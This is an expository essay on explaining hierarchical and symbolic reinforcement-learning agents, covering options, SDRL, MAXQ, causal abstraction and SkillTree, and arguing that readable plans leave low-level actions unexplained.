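# Interpreting plans and interpreting actions in hierarchical and symbolic reinforcement learning

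## How hierarchical and symbolic agents are built, and what it means to explain them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The strongest agents usually rely on deep neural networks, and inspecting the numbers in a network does not reveal why the agent acts as it does. One response is to divide the agent so that a planner, a set of rules or a small decision tree chooses a sequence of named subtasks ("go to the key", then "open the door"), and a neural network works out the movements within each subtask. A person can follow the plan, but it does not necessarily explain why the agent stepped left instead of right at a particular moment. Researchers have tried a range of methods to explain these individual actions.

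### States, actions and values

In a standard test problem in the field, an agent drives a taxi on a five-by-five grid. This example illustrates the basic terms. At each step the agent observes the *state*, meaning the taxi's location, the passenger's location and the passenger's destination. It then picks a *primitive action*, the smallest choice available to it, such as driving one square north or letting the passenger out. The environment responds with a new state and a number, the *reward*. In *SDRL* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), the reward is −1 for every move, +50 for a correct drop-off and −10 for an attempt to pick up or drop off in the wrong place. A *policy* maps states to actions, either by fixing one action for each state or by giving every available action a probability.

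The *action value*, written Q(s, a), is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁, r₂, … are the rewards that follow, E is the average over anything random, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces rewards more the later they come. Suppose the taxi has its passenger aboard, is two squares from the destination and will drive perfectly after this step. Without discounting (γ = 1), driving toward the destination is worth −1 − 1 + 50 = 48. Driving away leaves three squares to cover, so it is worth −1 − 3 + 50 = 46. Trying to drop the passenger off here is worth −10 − 2 + 50 = 38. With γ = 0.9, driving away is worth 29.4 and driving toward the destination 38.6. The gap is wider because the detour delays the reward of 50 by two steps.

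An agent that knows these values picks the action with the highest one. The values rank the actions, but each is a single total that combines the penalty for driving with the reward at the end. On a small grid, a programmer could at least print the whole table. A video game that reaches the agent as raw pixels has far too many states for a table, so a neural network estimates Q or produces the policy directly, and nobody can look up where a given number came from.

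### Two levels of decision

Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game long used as a hard case, shows why an agent might need a second level of control. In the first room the player has to climb down ladders, reach a key (100 points), and carry it back to a door (300 points). Perfect play takes more than 200 primitive actions, and the game gives no reward before the key. An agent that starts out moving more or less at random rarely reaches the key, so it has no reward to learn from, and the early deep networks often scored zero. Later deep agents have beaten the human benchmark on the whole Atari suite, but Penzkofer, Schaefer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Int-HRL* that many solutions to this game use billions of frames.

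A hierarchical agent divides its decisions between two policies. The *high-level policy* picks a subtask, such as "go to the key". The *low-level policy* then chooses primitive actions until the subtask ends, and the high-level policy picks again. The high-level policy may make seven decisions while the low-level policy makes two hundred.

The standard formal version of a subtask is the *option*, which Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩:

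- I, the initiation set, contains the states in which the option may start.
- π, the option's policy, gives the probability of each primitive action in each state while the option runs.
- β, the termination condition, gives for each state the probability that the option stops there.

Their example is an option for opening a door. I limits it to states with a door, π covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and β ends the option once the door is open. To execute options, the high-level policy selects one whose initiation set contains the current state. The agent draws an action from π, and the environment moves to a new state. The option then either stops, with the probability that β assigns to that state, or draws another action. When it stops, the high-level policy selects again. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) still uses the same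 triple.

In the 1999 paper, a primitive action is a special case of an option, one that always stops after a single step, so a high-level policy can mix subtasks with single moves. The agent's action depends on the option it is following as well as on the state. The same explorer on the same ladder may climb up or down depending on whether it is fetching the key or heading for the door. An explanation of the action that omits the current subtask therefore omits one of its causes. Sutton and colleagues also wrote that options, unlike the indivisible actions of earlier theory, are no longer black boxes. They meant that a learning algorithm can examine and change their internal structure. The triple does not require π to be something a person can read.

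### What makes a model symbolic

In many hierarchical agents a subtask is just an index or a learned vector, so knowing that option 7 follows option 3 gives a person little idea of what the agent is doing. A symbolic model describes the task in terms that people already use. Its *objects* are things such as the taxi, the passenger, the key and the door. Its *predicates* are statements about those objects that are true or false at a given moment, such as "has the key". Its *rules* specify what must be true before a subtask can run (its preconditions) and what will be true afterwards (its effects). For example, if the taxi and passenger are on the same square, picking up makes "passenger aboard" true.

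Lyu and colleagues write their rules in a formal action language. The main form is "a causes A₀ if A₁, …, Aₘ", where a is a subtask and the A's are statements about the world. A second form lists conditions under which a subtask is impossible, and a third makes facts persist by default, so an explorer who has the key still has it after climbing three ladders. Given a starting state, a goal and these rules, an off-the-shelf planner searches for a chain of subtasks in which each subtask leaves a state that meets the preconditions of the next.

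A *symbol grounding* function F connects the statements the planner reasons about to the pixels the game supplies. It takes a symbolic state and a raw image and returns true or false. To decide whether the explorer has picked up the key, a perception module can check whether the box around the explorer overlaps the box around the key. F also turns the planner's steps into options almost mechanically. For a step from "at the lower left ladder, no key" to "at the key", the initiation set is every screen on which F returns true for the starting state, and β is 1 on every screen on which F returns true for the end state and 0 elsewhere. Lyu and colleagues named six locations in the first room and obtained 13 subtasks this way. The option's policy, π, is a deep network that learns by trial and error how to get from one state to the other.

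The construction explicitly assumes that a human expert can fairly easily write a rough set of rules and that good perception modules are easy to obtain. The second assumption affects how much anyone should trust the plan. If F wrongly detects that the explorer has a key, the plan will be just as readable but wrong about the game.

Such an agent's behavior can be explained at two levels. A *plan-level explanation* gives the subtask the agent is pursuing and why that subtask comes next. For example, the explorer is heading for the key because it needs the key to open the door. An *action-level explanation* gives the reason the agent chose one primitive action over the alternatives in a particular state, such as why the explorer jumped when it did and not a step later.

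Symbolic policies do not need a hierarchy. A short rule list can map states directly to primitive actions, and a person can then read the whole policy.

### Hierarchy came first, interpretability later

Researchers introduced hierarchy to improve performance, not to explain agents. Sutton and colleagues wanted faster planning and learning, and *A compact, hierarchical Q-function decomposition* (2012) describes the whole field as using prior knowledge, in the form of constraints on the policy, to speed up learning. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) separates the benefits of hierarchy. An agent that commits to a subtask explores further than one that reconsiders at every step. When a reward arrives, it is easier to work out which of seven decisions led to it than which of two hundred. A skill learned for one task can also be used in another.

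They also list interpretability as a benefit "of a different character", but warn that not all hierarchical algorithms produce interpretable behaviour. Their example is a robot finding its way through a building. The forces at its joints mean little to an observer, whereas "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor" make sense immediately. That seems right, but these subgoals don't make the joint forces any easier to interpret.

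Researchers vary in how carefully they describe the interpretability of their own systems. Lyu and colleagues claimed "task-level interpretability", which limits the claim to the task level. Penzkofer and colleagues go further and call agents that achieve one sub-goal after another "directly interpretable". Their main experimental result, however, is about training time. Sub-goals inferred from the eye movements of human players cut the training needed for the first room of Montezuma's Revenge from around 2.3 million steps to about 450,000.

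### Readable policies, after-the-fact accounts and faithfulness

Testing a claim of interpretability requires a definition of the word, and the literature does not agree on one. Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, observe that many papers use "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms while others insist on a difference. Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, draw a useful distinction. They treat interpretability as a passive quality of the model, and explainability as something people do to the model from outside, usually after training and often with a surrogate model.

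A policy is *interpretable by design* when a person can read it directly, as with a short rule list. A *post-hoc explanation* comes from a separate method applied to a policy that nobody can read, such as a large neural network. The method might highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the network, or train a small decision tree to imitate the network and show people the tree.

A model in a readable format can still be hard to understand. Glanois and colleagues call a model *simulatable* if a person could work through it by hand, a test that a very deep decision tree fails but a neural network with a few hidden units may pass. They call it *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation makes intuitive sense, which rules out a simple formula over obscure inputs. They recommend applying these tests separately to each component of a reinforcement learning system, since a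 single verdict on the whole reveals little. In a two-level agent, for example, the planner can pass both tests while the low-level network fails both.

An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what caused the agent's choice, and merely plausible if a listener would accept it but it may not report the cause. For example, Lyu and colleagues placed a coupon worth 10 on their taxi grid. Suppose a taxi carrying a passenger turns toward the coupon, and an onlooker explains that the destination lies in that direction. The destination may well lie there, but the taxi may have turned because of the coupon. A tree that imitates a network can mislead in the same way, since it can agree with the network on every state anyone has tried and still reach its answers by different tests. This risk largely disappears when the rules given as the explanation are the rules that chose the action.

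In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that the faithfulness of explanations of language-processing software should be judged by degree, because explanations may never meet a yes-or-no standard. Degrees also suit hierarchical agents, since an explanation can be exact about the subtask and vague about the movement.

How much detail a person needs depends on what they already know, and is separate from faithfulness. Krajna and colleagues give the example of a man with lung trouble who lives near a waste incinerator. Someone who knows his address needs to hear what the airborne particles do to lungs, while someone who already knows about the particles needs only the address. Similarly, an engineer who already has the robot's plan on a screen learns nothing from a plan-level explanation.

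### Policy, sequence, action

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, October 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by what each method explains and how. Each method explains the agent's policy, a particular sequence of interactions with the environment, or a single action in a given situation.

| Target | What the user learns | Ways of explaining, with the number of works |
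|---|---|---|
| Policy | How the agent behaves in general | Readable policies (88), readable models of the environment (49), summaries of behaviour (29), visual analysis (10) |
| Sequence | Why one stretch of behaviour went as it did | Comparison with an alternative sequence (6), the most important moments (4), readable models of the environment (3) |
| Single action | Why the agent chose this action in this state | Features of the state that mattered (54), expected outcomes (31) |

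Saulières places hierarchical agents among the policies that are "inherently understandable", with rules, decision trees, equations and programs, although a reader might expect them in the middle row because a subtask is a stretch of behaviour. They are the largest group there, with 20 of 54 works, but only 12 of the 20 focus on interpretability. In three, including the agent that Lyu and colleagues built, a planner produces the upper level. In four others, the high-level or low-level policies have readable symbols or natural-language descriptions attached.

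Saulières places all such methods at the policy level because their main product is a readable form of the policy, from which the explanation of any one action follows. This holds for a decision tree whose leaves are primitive actions, since a person can explain an action by tracing the path from the root to its leaf. When a planner sits on top of a neural network, the tracing stops at a subtask. A work's place in this group therefore does not establish whether anyone can explain the agent's movements. Among the 20 works, Saulières describes only one, by Rietz and colleagues (2023), as giving both policy-level and action-level explanations. It does so by combining the hierarchy with reward decomposition, a separate technique that splits the reward into named parts.

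## Formal analysis: why a readable plan does not fix the actions

When a planner sits on top of a neural network, an agent's behavior can be traced only as far as a subtask, because a step of the plan determines where an option can start and when it ends but not which actions it takes. In the agent that Lyu and colleagues built, each step runs from one symbolic state, s, to another, s′. The grounding function F, which checks a symbolic state against a screen, turns s into the option's initiation set and s′ into its termination condition. The third part of the option, its policy π, can be any function from screens to primitive actions. For the step from the lower left ladder to the key, one explorer might climb straight up, while another waits, jumps twice and then climbs. Both start on a permitted screen and finish on a screen where F returns true for s′, so both have carried out the same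 step of the same plan. Even a policy that walks into a wall forever fits the definition of π, although its option never ends.

Training then settles on one policy, for reasons that do not appear in the plan. The network receives a bonus on any screen where the option ends and the game's ordinary reward everywhere else. In Montezuma's Revenge, the bonus was 1 and the penalty for losing a life was 1. This favours policies that reach the end of the option quickly and without losing a life. If two routes do this equally well, the choice between them can depend on the network's random starting weights and the moves it happened to try first.

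### Seventy routes for one subtask

On a small grid it is possible to count how much a plan leaves open. Take an empty five-by-five grid and the subtask "go from the top left corner to the bottom right corner". A shortest route has eight moves, four to the right and four down, in any order. The number of possible orders is

C(8, 4) = 8! / (4! × 4!) = 70

Someone who knows only the subtask, and has no reason to expect one shortest route over another, lacks log₂ 70 ≈ 6.1 bits of information about the route. The subtask leaves even more of the policy undetermined, because a policy specifies an action for every square the taxi might be on. Moving right and moving down are equally good on the 16 squares outside the bottom row and the right-hand column, so 2¹⁶ = 65,536 policies take a shortest route from every square. On a ten-by-ten grid there are 48,620 shortest routes from corner to corner,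 so the missing information about the route rises to 15.6 bits, while the plan still has one step.

Much of this missing information may be uninteresting. If every move costs 1, all 70 routes cost 8. The action values for "right" and "down" are then tied on those 16 squares, so the correct explanation for a move right is that the agent broke a tie.

If there is a flower bed on the centre square, 36 of the 70 routes cross it and 34 go round. There are six ways to reach the centre and six ways to go on from it, which gives the 36. If the flower bed is in the top right corner instead, exactly one route crosses it. The plan reads the same in every case. A gardener does not need all 6.1 bits of information about the route, only to know whether the taxi crosses the flower bed. The plan does not contain this information, and its vocabulary cannot express it until someone adds a symbol for flower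 beds. A penalty in the reward would teach the taxi to go round, which is an improvement, but a person reading the plan still could not tell that it does.

### Four sources of opacity

One reason a plan leaves actions unexplained is that many policies satisfy the same subtask, as the grid shows. Printing every policy as a table would not help, because the plan would still be compatible with thousands of tables. More detailed plans reduce the problem. "Go to the far corner and keep off the centre" cuts the 70 routes to 34, and adding a stop at the top right corner leaves only one. Taken to the limit, however, this produces a list of every move, which is no longer a plan. A better planner can therefore leave less unexplained, and a separate account of the learned policy can explain the rest, but an abstract plan will always leave some of the actions unexplained.

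Robots and video games add three more difficulties. One is that **torques and pixels have no agreed symbols**. *From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) points out that a robot's camera does not label doors "open" or "closed". People invented that distinction and chose where the boundary falls. They have words for the states of a door, but none for a particular twist of an elbow joint in response to a particular array of pixels. A taxi on a grid avoids the problem because everyone knows what "north" means. Better methods can partly help. In the same paper, a robot learned its own symbols from depth measurements, map locations and joint angles, and one of them turned out to indicate that a cupboard door was open. But those symbols describe the conditions under which skills start and end, not the movements in between, and a person still has to work out what each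 one stands for.

There are also far more actions than subtasks. Each of the seven subtasks in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge takes about 30 primitive actions. A robot arm that receives fifty commands a second executes 3,000 in a minute. No method will remove this difficulty, because the task determines the number of actions. An explainer can only be selective, by answering when someone asks or by picking out the moments when the choice mattered.

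Finally, **the low-level policy is a large network**. Lyu and colleagues used one with three image-processing layers followed by a layer of 512 units. With the input usual for this design (four frames of 84 by 84 pixels), it has about 1.7 million weights. This source is the easiest to remove, at least in principle, because a designer can train a short decision tree or a small program to do the network's job. Whether the replacement plays as well has to be tested. Replacing the network would not help with the other sources. A taxi that steers by a lookup table has no network, but its plan is still consistent with 65,536 tables.

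### What a hierarchy hides on purpose

Leaving out the lower level's details was an early design goal. Dayan and Hinton, in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, built a maze-solving agent as a chain of managers, small learning programs that each set tasks for the manager below and reward it for completing them. Under a principle they called *information hiding*, each manager receives the state of the maze only at the coarseness of its own choices. It does not receive the choices made further down, and the sub-manager below it does not receive the manager's own task. For each task it sets, a manager does need the conditions for success and some measure of how much effort success took. A person reading the top level of a plan is in much the same position, with access to the outcome and perhaps the effort it took.

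The other principle, *reward hiding*, affects what counts as a correct explanation of an action. A sub-manager is rewarded for carrying out an order even when the order was a mistake, and earns nothing for reaching the overall goal by disobeying. So "it moved south because its manager ordered a move to the southern region" can fully explain the lower level's action, whether or not going south made sense. The reason for the order lies with the manager, which doesn't observe the movement itself.

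In Dayan and Hinton's maze, the trained agent went north from one square although south was the better direction. Neither the layout around the agent nor the location of the goal would explain that move. Dayan and Hinton attributed such errors to the way they had divided the maze into quarters, and each quarter into quarters again. They also saw a more serious problem, which is that what happens to the agent next can depend on finer details than the high-level states record. In that case, the high-level managers may be unable to solve the task at all.

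Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, worked out when a subtask can safely ignore details of the state. In MAXQ, a programmer writes down the hierarchy and gives each subtask a stopping test and a local reward. A variable is irrelevant to a subtask if it does not affect the action outcomes, rewards or stopping tests of that subtask or of anything below it in the hierarchy. In the taxi problem, the passenger's location and destination are irrelevant to the subtask Navigate(t), which drives the taxi to location t, because a move north has the same effect and earns the same reward wherever the passenger is or wants to go. If the agent stores a value for every combination of 500 states, four targets and four directions, Navigate needs 8,000 numbers. If it ignores the passenger, it needs 25 squares × 4 targets × 4 directions = 400.

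This kind of hiding makes actions easier to explain. A Navigate policy that ignores the passenger has to choose the same direction in any two states that differ only in the passenger's location or destination. The theory can therefore rule out some false explanations of an action even when it does not identify the true cause. For example, the taxi cannot have turned north because the passenger was waving, unless the passenger's location set the target t.

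Dietterich also examined what the upper level can ignore about the lower one. In his example, the subtask Get fetches the passenger. Wherever the taxi starts, Get ends with the taxi at the passenger's starting location and the passenger aboard, so the value of everything that follows does not depend on where the taxi started. This holds only without discounting. With discounting, later rewards count for less the more steps Get takes, so the upper level's values depend on the length of the drive.

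MAXQ is also guaranteed to converge only to a *recursively optimal* policy, in which each subtask's policy is optimal for its own local reward, given the policies of the subtasks below it. Suppose a robot has the subtask "leave the room", the room has two doors, and the far door leads straight to the robot's destination. The near door is the right choice for the subtask, so it would be a mistake to explain that choice by the robot's final destination. Dietterich notes that the problem does not arise when a subtask has a single end state, and that careful local rewards can prevent it but require more work from the programmer.

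### What a planner needs to know

Konidaris and colleagues proved that a planner needs to know very little about the skills it combines. Let Z be the set of states the agent might start in, and consider a plan with two options, o₁ and o₂.

1. The agent can certainly start o₁ if every state in Z belongs to the initiation set of o₁, that is, if Z ⊆ I₁.
2. Running o₁ from somewhere in Z leaves the agent somewhere in a new set, Z₁. They call this set the *image* of o₁ from Z.
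3. The agent can certainly start o₂ if Z₁ ⊆ I₂.

The same two operations, taking an image and checking that it lies inside the next initiation set, determine whether a plan of any length is feasible. A plan is feasible if and only if it passes this test, so any other correct test must be equivalent to it. An earlier paper, *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning*, summarizes this by describing symbols for preconditions and effects as "both necessary and sufficient for high-level planning".

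The option's policy affects this test only through the image, so two options with the same initiation set and the same images are equally feasible in any plan, however differently they move. Konidaris and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to fetch a key and open a lock. They describe the task on a small grid, on a much larger grid and with a real robot. Once the robot has skills for approaching, grasping and unlocking, four true-or-false variables are enough in all three cases: whether the robot is near the key, whether it is next to the lock, whether it holds the key and whether the lock is open. Because the skills handle everything else, the plan is short enough to read and contains nothing about the movements.

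The plan's symbols do capture some details of the movement. Suppose the centre square of the taxi's grid holds a nail instead of a flower bed. A route across the nail ends with a flat tyre, and "drive to the next passenger" cannot start from there. The image then includes flat-tyre states that fall outside the next initiation set, so the plan fails the test. To get this right, a planner needs a symbol for the state of the tyres. With the flower bed, no later subtask fails, so the theorem requires no new symbol. A route detail therefore enters the plan's vocabulary when it affects what the agent can do next, but not when it matters only to bystanders.

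The paper's example of a troublesome skill is "walk through the door you are facing". Where the robot ends up, and so what it can do next, depends on which door it was facing. The paper therefore splits the skill into one option per door. It also extends the theory to uncertain outcomes, where the symbols have to give a plan's probability of success and its expected reward. If the reward included a penalty for damaged flowers, the damage would lower the expected reward somewhat, with no indication of the cause.

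### Plans that nothing can carry out

The argument so far has assumed that some sequence of actions carries out each step of the plan, which may not hold. Bacchus and Yang (1991), in *The Downward Refinement Property*, studied planners that first solve a simplified problem and then fill in the details. A hierarchy has the *downward refinement property* if, whenever the detailed problem has a solution, the planner can fill in the details of every abstract solution without changing the abstract part. In their later paper, *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, they call this "a strong requirement that is not often met in practice".

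Such planners often simplify by ignoring some preconditions. For a house with a locked door, the abstract plan might be "walk to the door, go in", which ignores the lock. If the key is under the mat, the planner inserts a step to fetch it. If the key is inside the house, no added step can make the plan work, and the planner has to back up and try the window. Bacchus and Yang model this with p, the probability that a given abstract solution can be filled in at the next level down. The downward refinement property is the case p = 1. If p = 0.9 and the levels are independent, a plan can be filled in through three levels without backing up about 73% of the time. Their experiments showed that abstraction speeds up planning only when most abstract solutions can be filled in, and sometimes slows it down when they cannot.

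If p is low, a plan read as an explanation may describe something that will never happen. In an agent that learns its movements, this failure occurs when the network never masters a subtask, as happened with three of the 13 subtasks that Lyu and colleagues defined.

The same model also includes B, the number of ways to refine an abstract solution at the next level. On the five-by-five grid, counting only shortest routes, B is 70. A high p does not reduce B. The downward refinement property guarantees that at least one refinement works but does not narrow down which one the agent will use. A hierarchy can therefore satisfy the property and still leave all 6.1 bits of uncertainty about the route.

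### When a plan is a true description of the machinery

A plan can be readable and feasible and still have no influence on the agent. For example, a game-playing agent might have a panel that displays "go to the key", while its network goes to the key because it has learned to do so from the pixels. The panel would be right every time, but it would not reflect how the network decides. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) follows earlier work in requiring a faithful interpretation to reflect a model's internal decision process as well as match its behaviour.

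Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, turn the second demand into a test. They treat both the machinery and its simplified description as *causal models*. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others, and an *intervention* on it sets some of the variables by hand. For a hierarchical agent, the low-level model M would contain pixels, network activations and movements. The high-level model M* would contain variables such as "current subtask" and "location reached". Two translations connect them. One, τ, converts a complete state of M into a state of M*, which is roughly what a grounding function does. The other, ω, converts interventions on M into interventions on M*. The high-level model is an exact description of the low-level one if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

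τ(Solve(Mᵢ)) = Solve(M*_ω(i))

where Solve gives the values on which all the variables settle. On the left, an experimenter changes something in the machinery, lets it run and describes the result in the plan's terms. On the right, the experimenter makes the corresponding change in the plan and works out what should follow. The two have to agree.

For the agent with the panel, the experimenter could change the stored subtask from "go to the key" to "go to the door" and leave everything else the same. Under the new plan, the explorer should end up at the door. If it still goes to the key, the displayed subtask was not among the causes of its movement. In the agent of Lyu and colleagues, by contrast, the planner's output determines which subtask the network pursues, so the plan does affect the agent's actions.

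A yes-or-no result is often too crude for a real network, so Geiger and colleagues also define a graded measure. In an *interchange intervention*, the experimenter runs the network on two inputs and copies an internal value from one run into the other. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of such swaps after which the network and the high-level model still produce the same output. If the two inputs are the same, the swap changes nothing, and the measure is just how often the two outputs agree. The panel would score perfectly in that case but could fail every swap between different inputs.

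A plan can pass the test for subtasks and still fail to describe the rest of the run correctly. Geiger and colleagues give an example of an abstraction that fails. A variable X can be 0 or 1, and Y equals X + 2. In the low-level model X is 0, so Y is 2. If the two values of X are merged into a single value, "True", the merged model allows Y to be either 2 or 3, so it is not an abstraction of the original. Suppose X is the taxi's route, with 0 for going round the flower bed and 1 for driving across it, and Y is the state of the flowers afterwards. The plan records both routes as "arrived". It can describe exactly where the taxi ends up, but it fails as a description of a world that includes the flowers, because it merges two routes that affect them differently.

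### Is the plan the right level to explain?

Someone could accept all of this and still think that explanations should describe the plan. The usual argument is that people can understand "reach the stairs" but not joint forces. Klissarov and colleagues add that people who can follow an agent's reasoning at the level of skills can also correct it at that level. For example, a person can tell a robot to take the lift, but hardly anyone could usefully tell it to apply less force at its left knee.

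A better argument, from the philosophy of causation, does not depend on human limitations. Geiger and colleagues retell Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that has been trained to peck at anything red and pecks at a crimson target. It is misleading to say that the bird pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. The cause that fits the effect is that the target was red. By the same reasoning, the robot is on the first floor because it was carrying out "descend to the first floor". Slightly different forces at its joints would also have got it there, so a complete list of the forces would be a worse explanation of why it is there. The same applies to the 70 routes when the choice between them doesn't matter.

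Yablo's test gives the opposite result for a different question. Suppose the gardener asks why the taxi drove over the flowers. "Because it was going to the far corner" now doesn't fit, because the taxi could have gone round them while carrying out the same subtask. So the right level of explanation depends on which effect needs explaining. The plan is the right level for explaining where the taxi arrives and the order in which things happen. It is too coarse to explain anything that differs between two ways of completing a subtask, and in driving, surgery or work around people that includes much of what can go wrong.

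Klissarov and colleagues value *modularity*, which lets an agent reuse the solution to a subtask without concern for how it works, and they compare this to calling a function from a software library. But they also warn that abstractions can hurt performance by obscuring important details. Their example is a door-opening skill that fails on a stuck door because the door needs an unusual push and jiggle. A plan-level account of this failure contains only the words "open the door", so an engineer who wants to fix it has to find out what the hand did.

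The comparison with software is less reassuring than it looks. Programmers can ignore the inside of a library function because somebody else has read it, tested it and documented its side effects. Nobody has read the weights of the door-opening network, and its only documentation is an initiation set and a stopping condition, which do not cover side effects. Even Penzkofer and colleagues, who claim direct interpretability, criticise deep reinforcement learning because its action-value networks lack explainability. A hierarchy adds a readable layer above such networks but does not make the networks themselves more readable.

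In *TDM*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2021) tried to build trust on the plan level alone. Their system gives each plan a trust score based on how often its subtasks succeed, which they argue is easier to measure when a subtask has a clear meaning. They acknowledge that interpretability can induce unwarranted trust in unreliable agents, and they expect the score to reduce that risk. It should do so for a taxi that often fails to arrive, but not for one that always arrives and drives across the flower bed on every trip, because that taxi's success ratio is still 100%.

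## Demonstrations: agents built to have readable plans

The formal argument shows that a readable plan leaves some of an agent's movements unexplained, but not how much of the agent's behavior the plan explains in practice. Several groups have built and run agents with readable plans. These demonstrations can show that such an agent is possible, that it completes its task, and whether the readable part reduces performance. They cannot show that people understand the agent better or predict its next move more accurately, because nobody in a demonstration has to read the plan and use it.

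### How SDRL works

SDRL, the agent that Lyu and colleagues built for the taxi grid and Montezuma's Revenge, has three parts that run in a loop.

1. The *planner* takes the human-written rules, the starting state and a table of learned values, and searches for a chain of subtasks that scores higher than the last one. A plan's score, or *quality*, is the sum of the values of its steps. Steps that the agent has never tried start with a very high value, so the planner includes them early.
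2. The *controller*, a deep network that estimates action values, practises each subtask in the chain and learns which primitive actions complete it.
3. The *meta-controller* computes each subtask's success ratio, which is the share of the previous 100 episodes in which the controller completed it. It turns that ratio into a reward, updates the subtask's value and returns the value to the planner.

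The loop ends when the planner cannot find a better chain. Lyu and colleagues proved that the final plan is the best one if the meta-controller's values have converged. The proof covers the order of the subtasks but not the movements within them.

The conversion in the third step depends on a threshold of 90%. In Montezuma's Revenge, a subtask above the threshold gets −10, which favours short plans, and a subtask below it gets −100. A plan of seven reliable subtasks therefore totals −70, which is higher than the total for any plan with an unreliable subtask. The planner receives only these values about the controller, so it cannot distinguish a subtask that fails because the explorer jumps too late from one that fails because the explorer never moves.

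On the taxi grid, the planner's values gave a readable reason for a change of plan. Lyu and colleagues started the reward for delivering the passenger at 50 and cut it by 5 after every 2,000 episodes. At first the best plan is to collect a coupon worth 10 and then deliver the passenger. Once the delivery reward has fallen to 15, the best plan is to collect the coupon and leave the passenger behind. SDRL switched to the new plan, but an earlier system kept delivering because its designers had written the delivery into its goal. The reason for SDRL's switch can be read from the planner's table, where the plan with the passenger has a lower total.

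### The first room of Montezuma's Revenge

The game is a harder test because most moves earn no reward. After about 500,000 samples, each a single step of experience, SDRL found a three-subtask plan for getting the key. After about 1.5 million, it had a seven-subtask plan that scored the maximum of 400. In this plan, the explorer goes from the middle platform to the lower right ladder, the lower left ladder and the key, returns the same way to the platform, and crosses to the door on the right. The baseline, hDQN, is a two-level deep agent that learns the order of its subtasks by trial and error, without a planner. It did not reliably reach 400 by 2.5 million samples.

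This is good evidence that planning over well-chosen subtasks speeds up learning, but not that readability does. If someone replaced "key" and "lower left ladder" with random strings in the rules and the perception module, the planner would find the same plans at the same speed, but nobody could read them. Lyu and colleagues credit part of SDRL's steadier learning to subtask definitions that are easier to learn than hDQN's. They call interpretability "a qualitative metric" and offer charts of when the agent learned each subtask as evidence of it.

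The charts and the names are both useful to a developer. Ten of the 13 subtasks reached the success threshold. The other three were the trips from the lower right ladder straight to the key, from the key straight back to that ladder, and from that ladder straight to the door. Each skips a stop in the successful plan, so a person who knows the room can guess that these trips were too long to learn in one piece. That pattern would be harder to spot with hDQN's less detailed subtasks.

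The subtask names do not explain what happened to Subtask 8, in which the explorer goes from the lower right ladder to the left of a rotating skull. Its success ratio reached 90% and then quickly fell to 0. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to "the instability of DQN", the known tendency of deep Q-learning to lose skills it has already acquired. That general cause is plausible, but it does not identify the specific failure. The explorer may have begun to mistime its movement around the skull, taken a new route and fallen, or stopped at the foot of the ladder. The symbolic description of the subtask was the same before and after the collapse, and the planner responded only by dropping the subtask.

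The collapse may also have affected the plan. The list of subtasks contains two routes from the lower right ladder to the key, one by the lower left ladder and one past the skull. Each takes two subtasks, so the routes would tie if all four subtasks were reliable. The final plan uses the lower left ladder, probably in part because the route past the skull needs Subtask 8, which failed for reasons that lie inside the network. So even the reason for choosing the next subtask, which should be clear from the planner, can depend on the unreadable part of the agent.

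### SkillTree and its numbered skills

SDRL needs an expert to write the rules and name the locations. *SkillTree* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a robot controller that finds its own subtasks and uses a decision tree to choose among them. A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no tests that ends at a leaf containing the decision. Trees are easy to follow but work poorly for robot arms, which need several continuous numbers at every moment over long tasks. Wen and colleagues therefore have the tree choose from a short list of skills and a neural network produce the numbers. They train the system in three stages.

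The first stage cuts recordings of a robot at work into short segments of equal length. An encoder network compresses each segment into a vector, and the system replaces that vector with the nearest entry in a small table called a *codebook*. A second network, the decoder, learns to reproduce the robot's actions from the current state and the chosen entry. After training, the codebook holds 16 entries for a simulated kitchen, and each entry stands for a kind of movement. In the second stage, reinforcement learning trains a tree to pick an entry at regular intervals, and the decoder turns each pick into movements. The third stage replaces this tree with a simpler one.

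The tree in the second stage is a *soft decision tree*, a design that Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, introduced for classifying images and other data. An ordinary tree tests one input at a time, such as "is the kettle's height above 1.2?". A node in a soft tree computes a weighted sum of all the inputs, x, and turns it into a probability of taking the right-hand branch:

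p(x) = σ(x·w + b)

Here w is the node's list of weights, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probabilities multiply along a path, so if the first node gives probability 0.9 to going right and the next gives 0.8, the leaf reached by going right twice has probability 0.72. Because every step is smooth, the training methods used for neural networks can adjust all the weights at once.

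Frosst and Hinton's soft tree takes its answer from the most probable leaf, so the nodes on one path explain each decision. Averaging over all the leaves was slightly more accurate, but then every node contributes to every answer. On handwritten digits, a neural network scored 99.21%, a soft tree trained on the correct labels 94.45%, and a soft tree trained partly on the network's predictions 96.76%. A person can view each node's weights as a picture. The node that separates 3 from 8, for instance, responds to ink in the two gaps that, if filled, would turn a 3 into an 8.

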